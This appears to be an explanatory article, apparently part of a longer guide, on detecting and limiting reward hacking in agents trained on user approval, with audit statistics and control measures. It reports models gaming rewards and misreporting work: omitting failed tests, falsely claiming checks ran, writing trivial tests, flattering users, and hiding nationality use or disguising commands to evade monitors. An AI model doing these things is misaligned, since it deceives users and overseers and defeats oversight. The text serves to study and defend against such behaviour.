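The reply is right as long as reviewers approve what serves the user's interests. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. Training on human feedback improves welfare when the objective is stable and matches what people value, but it can amplify errors when the learned reward differs from true quality.

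A user's approval stops matching their interest when the approval depends on something they don't know or haven't noticed. Two similar changes in an agent's behaviour can differ in whether they win approval this way.

| What the agent learned | Adapting to the user | Exploiting inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Write shorter reports | The user knows what the reports leave out | The reports leave out failed tests |
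| Give fewer warnings | The user has asked for fewer and knows the risks | Warnings disappear for users who seldom read them |
| Skip the tests | The user wants a quick prototype | The user believes the tests have passed |
| Ask for one broad permission | The user understands what it covers | The user sees only a harmless example |

The most direct way to tell the two columns apart is to check whether people still approve once they know the relevant facts, since the approval rate can't distinguish them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, stating the consequence of an action cut approval of violations by more than half, while approval of harmless requests fell only slightly. Apparently, people had approved many of the violations because they hadn't seen or understood the consequences. If an agent's shorter reports are a real improvement, users should still prefer them after seeing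 the full version.

Careful checks of approved work provide evidence separate from the approval rate. Suppose a second agent also raises its approval rate from 65% to 82%, but by increasing good approved work from 60% to 77%, while wrong approvals stay at 5%. Experts who examined 100 approvals from this agent would find about 6 bad ones, compared with about 29 for the agent in the first table.

It also helps to know what the agent is responding to when it treats users differently. An agent that adapts to users should respond to their instructions, edits and stated preferences. If it instead takes more risks when people answer quickly or are late in a long session, it is responding to their inattention. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model did tailor its behaviour to different users, but the ones it targeted were those whose approval it could win with harmful advice.

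A user's immediate decision can disagree with later evidence. If a user knowingly accepts an untested prototype that later fails, a label based on the outcome would count the approval as a mistake. Alarming wording can also lead people to reject an action they would accept after calmer thought. In such cases, the developer needs to find out what the user knew and intended when they made the decision.

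It is harder to say whether praise serves users or only pleases them, because some people who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might have still liked it after learning why it praised them. Behaviour that could hurt them, such as encouraging impulsive decisions, is a stronger reason for withdrawing it, because users who rate an answer straight away don't yet know how the decision will turn out. OpenAI says that user feedback is critical but that the company is responsible for interpreting it correctly.

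A developer who takes on that responsibility can also be wrong about what is good for users. In the simulations, the models often wrote in their reasoning that deceiving people was for those people's own benefit. Before overriding a preference, a developer should therefore show a sample of users what the agent did, what it left out and what happened afterwards, and ask whether they would approve it again.

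## Detecting the drift and keeping it small

Approvals alone can't show whether the approved work was correct, so a developer needs evidence that isn't used in training. This evidence can come from an expert's review of a sample of actions or from a complaint that arrives weeks later.

### Pairing each measure with an independent one

For every measure that the agent could learn to raise, the developer can track another that plays no part in training.

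| Measure the agent could learn to improve | Measure to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of approved actions that experts find acceptable |
| Edits still in place after an hour | Changes that someone reverts or repairs within 90 days |
| Edit cost | Facts missing from drafts, compared with texts that users wrote without a draft |
| Interruptions | Unacceptable actions in a random sample of uninterrupted sessions |
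| Thumbs-up ratings | Complaints and cancellations in the following weeks |

Two quick reactions from the same users make a poor pair, as the GPT-4o update showed.

The change in the gap between two measures matters more than its size. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a cheap AI judge's scores as the reward. Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one from another company scored answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the cheap judge's climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. If one judge were consistently stricter, that could explain a steady gap, but not one score falling while the other rises.

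A 5-point gap between approval and audited quality may only mean that experts are stricter than users. If the gap grows to 15 points, something has changed, though not necessarily the agent. Reviewers may have become less careful, or users may be giving the agent harder tasks. A monitoring routine can help separate these causes.

1. Choose the pairs before training, and write down how large a change would block a release.
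2. Keep a random 5% of users on an older version.
3. Each week, draw an audit sample from both versions, including actions that ran without a prompt.
4. Have experts judge each action without knowing the version or the reviewer's decision.
5. Compare the gaps by version and by type of action. Update them when slower evidence arrives, such as reverted changes.

If the gap grows for both versions, the new version is probably not the cause.

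### Three versions that look better and better

The table shows an invented agent whose developer audits 770 actions from each version.

| Version | Approval rate | Turns interrupted | Unacceptable actions in the audit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 9% | 8 (1.0%) | Release it and use it as the baseline |
| B | 96% | 7% | 13 (1.7%) | Limit it to a few users and audit more |
| C | 98% | 5% | 23 (3.0%) | Withdraw it, restore A and find the cause |

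Version C does best on approvals and interruptions, but it takes almost three times as many unacceptable actions as version A. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

B is harder to judge, because a difference as large as the one between A and B would occur by chance about 27% of the time. If the developer releases B and then compares C only with B, the difference between B and C isn't statistically significant either (about 9%). Each step would pass the test even though quality fell a lot overall. Developers should therefore compare each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version.

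### How many actions to audit

The audit size depends on the smallest rise that the developer wants to notice. Let *p*₁ be the old share of unacceptable actions and *p*₂ the new one. The number of actions needed from each period is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real rise of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 1% to 3%,

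*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 764,

and a slightly more exact formula gives about 770. A rise from 1% to 1.7% would take about 4,300 actions from each period, which is why B is so hard to judge. Experts' mistakes also increase the number. If they miss half of the unacceptable actions, a rise from 1% to 3% looks like one from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the audit has to be twice as large.

Sampling more from risky actions can make the audit much smaller. Suppose one action in ten is a deletion, a payment or an upload, and the unacceptable share of these rises from 8% to 28% while the share among all other actions stays at 0.2%. The overall share rises from about 1% to 3%, but the developer can detect the change with fewer than 60 risky actions from each period. The audit should still include some of the other actions, in case the agent starts causing harm in a way that nobody classed as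 risky. The developer can still estimate the overall share by weighting each sampled action by the inverse of its probability of being sampled.

Frequent releases make any audit difficult. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, testing each version at the 5% level would produce about seven false alarms a month even if nothing had changed, and few teams could audit 770 actions from every version. Pooling a week's versions makes the audit feasible, but a bad version may then run for days before anyone notices. For risky actions, less frequent releases may be better.

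Small tests can also mislead a developer who is choosing between versions, because the version with the highest score is often just the luckiest one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on a set of 500. At a true score near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4 points with 500.

### Testing the reviewers

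An audit shows what the agent did, but not how well reviewers catch bad requests. Anthropic measured how well they do by showing each tester one dangerous command, and a developer can run similar tests routinely. The software occasionally shows the reviewer a request whose correct decision is already known, records what the reviewer decides, and doesn't run the request. It then explains that this was a test and shows the agent's real request.

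If a team answers 2,000 requests a week and one in 200 is a dangerous test, the developer has 100 answers to tests after ten weeks, enough to measure a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. Some tests should be harmless requests that look alarming, such as `rm -rf dist/`, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual.

Test requests also help explain a bad audit. If reviewers' catch rate on comparable tests has fallen, they have probably become less careful. If it has stayed at 60% while more unacceptable actions get through, the agent is either proposing more of them or making them harder to spot. Experts can tell which by examining a sample of all proposals, including rejected ones. If reviewers catch 60% of the tests but only 30% of the agent's own bad proposals, the agent's mistakes are harder to spot than the tests.

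The tests take time, and users who discover that some prompts are fake may stop trusting the real ones. Worse, someone who assumes an alarming request is a test may approve it. Developers should tell people in advance that tests will occur, ask for their consent, and never use the results to punish anyone.

Reviewers can also learn to recognise tests, especially if the wording repeats or the request has nothing to do with the task. Their catch rate then rises although they are no more careful with real requests. A developer can check for this by comparing catch rates on new and reused tests. A catch rate of 90% on reused tests and 55% on new ones means the old tests no longer measure attention. Developers also have to keep answers to test requests out of the training data, since the agent never proposed those actions.

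### Limiting how hard training pushes

Monitoring finds drift after it has begun. Developers can also limit how far training exploits the errors in a reward.

One way to keep the drift small is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, as the edit-cost method does. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on school mathematics, with another small AI model as the judge.

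| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| No limit | 1.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients, where a tiny change in the model greatly changes the reward, on the theory that they often come from errors in the judge. In a similar run with no limit, a smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. The distance penalty helped that model much less, raising its accuracy only from 20.7% to 24.2%.

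A distance penalty also can't tell good approved work from bad. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result that the best possible model under such a penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(reward / β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Two approved outputs have the same reward, so both probabilities grow by the same factor. If the starting model writes eight honest summaries for every misleading one, and reviewers approve both kinds, the ratio stays at eight to one. The penalty stops the mix from getting worse, but also from getting better. In a tiny model that learned multiplication, a strong penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept wrong answers that ordinary training would have removed.

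Stopping training early is simpler. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model from step 240 was better than the one from step 600, but only the stronger judge's score showed when to stop. Checks have to be frequent. In simulated training jobs, *EvalStop* (2026) saved 24% of the planned computing by checking after every 5% of training, and less than 1% by checking after every 30%. But stopping early leaves the flaw in the reward, so the model can exploit it again in the next training run.

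Developers can also use the reward to rank outputs instead of training on it directly, as Meta did with its reaction predictors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that choosing the best of *N* outputs keeps the result close to the original model unless *N* is extremely large. But a larger *N* also makes it more likely that the chosen output scored well by mistake. If 1% of outputs are flawed but get the highest scores, the chance of having at least one among 4 candidates is about 4% (1 − 0.99⁴), and among 100 it is about 63%. Choosing at random among several high scorers reduces this risk. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that this helped modestly with robot control, but no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

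### Adding a few trustworthy labels

The limits above restrain training but do not correct the reward. Mixing in labels from real outcomes or careful audits adds the missing information about which approved work was good.

Labeling a small fraction of the training data can be enough to limit drift. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on mathematics using its own estimate of whether each answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its answers with empty assurances that they were right. Averaging the judgments of four models didn't prevent the collapse, because the same assurances fooled most of them. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the training questions largely prevented it, and 10% kept accuracy stable.

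Moya and colleagues tested audits in their digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had left only 2.2% of answers correct. They used audited answers to push the model away from errors that the verifier accepted, while trying not to slow the rise in acceptance. The model got 97.2% of answers right when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

The labels in both experiments were certain to be correct, but auditors' judgments of an agent's work rarely are. Most teams could also check far fewer than a quarter of all approvals. Once a developer trains on a set of audits, the agent can learn what the auditors miss, so release decisions should use a separate sample of audits, preferably judged by different people.

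### Approving single steps without rewarding their consequences

Some reward hacks need several steps, each of which looks harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gave a model programming problems to solve in two steps. The model first wrote tests, which a judge scored for being valid and correct. It then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its total reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

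Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it looks for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps don't count. Suppose an agent writes tests and then code. Thorough tests score 0.9 and lead to a coding reward of 0.5, while trivial tests score 0.8 and lead to 1.0. MONA favors the thorough tests because it compares only 0.9 with 0.8, whereas adding the coding rewards would favor the trivial tests, 1.8 to 1.4.

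| First step | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | 0.8 |

MONA favours thorough tests over the trivial ones that ordinary training favours. Both methods used the same scores in the experiment, but the MONA model earned less reward and wrote better code.

An approval gate already collects the kind of judgment that MONA requires, because the reviewer decides before anyone knows the result. If an agent is rewarded only according to that judgment, it gains nothing by requesting a broad permission now so that it can upload something later without approval.

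This protection depends on keeping later results out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a simulation of the rest of the task, the hacking returned. Using outcome labels therefore conflicts with this protection. Rewarding code that passes its tests can catch a persuasive but faulty proposal, but it can also encourage the agent to weaken the tests in advance. Outcome labels are safest when the agent can't influence how the outcome is measured, for example when someone else writes the tests.

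MONA doesn't help with hacks that take only one step, such as flattering a reviewer or leaving out a failed test. It may also prevent the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first.

### Keeping the permission model out of the reward

If a developer subtracts a point whenever the permission model blocks an action, the agent could avoid the penalty by behaving better or by disguising its commands, and blocks would become rarer either way. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn in *SimHack* that putting a monitor into the reward can teach a model to hide its cheating.

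Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows that a model can keep misbehaving even when a monitor detects almost nothing. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the right decision in the invented data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary training, the penalties were close to zero, but the model still used nationality. In one case, it described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. Training with MONA prevented this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still hid it, so the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding.

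The permission model should therefore block actions without affecting the reward directly. Blocking still affects the reward indirectly, because it makes the task harder to finish, so the agent benefits from finding a command that gets through. A developer can check whether the agent is learning to do this by running a second permission model on the log, without using its verdicts to train the agent or block actions. If the first model blocks fewer actions over time while the second flags as many as before, the agent has probably learned to evade the first.

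### Predicting which loophole training will find

Developers can look for weaknesses before training starts. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that the easiest flaw to get past a judge is often not the first one that training exploits. The model also has to produce it often enough to earn a reward. They call the combination exposure:

exposure = number of outputs × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts.

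The same calculation for an approval log might look like this, with invented figures for 10,000 requests.

| Flaw | How often the agent does it | How often reviewers approve it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a failed test | 2% | 60% | 120 |
| Claims to have run a check | 0.5% | 40% | 20 |
| Hides an upload inside a script | 0.1% | 95% | 9.5 |

Reviewers are worst at spotting the hidden upload, but the agent would probably learn to exploit the missing test result first. The developer should still fix the upload because of the harm it could do.

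Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with seven AI judges. The model exploited a judge in 12 of 36 runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's starting habits alone identified it in 2. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one flaw and recorded a prediction before training. Three of the predictions were right.

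The evidence comes from one small model and 14 known types of flaw. The flaws were so rare in the model's normal output that the researchers had to add them to its earlier training. Exposure predicts only the first flaw, and in several runs another later took over, so a developer should repeat the calculation after every fix and every new version. Nobody has yet tested the calculation with human reviewers.

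A flaw that can be exploited on every task may deserve fixing before many flaws that each affect only one. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a faulty verifier that removed the same number of errors. One stopped the verifier from accepting a single wrong answer that it had accepted on every problem, and the other stopped it from accepting wrong answers specific to each problem. The first repair led to accuracy 8 points higher than the second at the standard training speed and 38 points higher at a faster one. For an agent, the equivalent of that single wrong answer might be a phrase like "all checks passed" that wins approval for any kind of request.

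Developers may also be able to predict when cheating will take over. Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten training runs of a small coding model and used it to predict the step at which a larger model would cheat in half of its answers. The typical error was 11.3%. When they used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, this point came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. Developers of real products would need to stop training long before a model cheated in half of its answers.

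### When to remove prompts, release a version or go back

Before removing prompts for a type of action, the developer should be able to show that

- audits put the acceptable share above the threshold for the harm involved, for example with 600 clean cases for a threshold of 0.995;
- users can undo the action, or a fixed rule limits the damage;
- the permission model blocks most bad actions in a test set that nobody used to improve it;
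- random audits will continue after the prompts have gone.

Before releasing a new version, the developer should be able to show that

- audited quality is no worse than the fixed baseline, both overall and for each risky type of action, in an audit large enough to notice the smallest rise that matters;
- no approval measure has pulled away from its pair;
- the agent completes at least as many requests, so the improvement doesn't come from avoiding hard ones;
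- the most exposed flaws have not become more common;
- the previous version is ready to restore.

The software should start asking again if

- one unacceptable action causes serious harm that nobody can undo, however good the averages look;
- the audited share of unacceptable actions passes the limit set before release;
- complaints or reverted changes become more common than among users of the older version;
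- the agent gets a new model, new tools or access to more sensitive data;
- the audits stop or fall far behind.

Asking reviewers again helps only if they catch bad requests, which Anthropic's testers seldom did. The software should block actions that could do serious harm until the developer has found the cause and confirmed with test requests that reviewers can recognise the danger.
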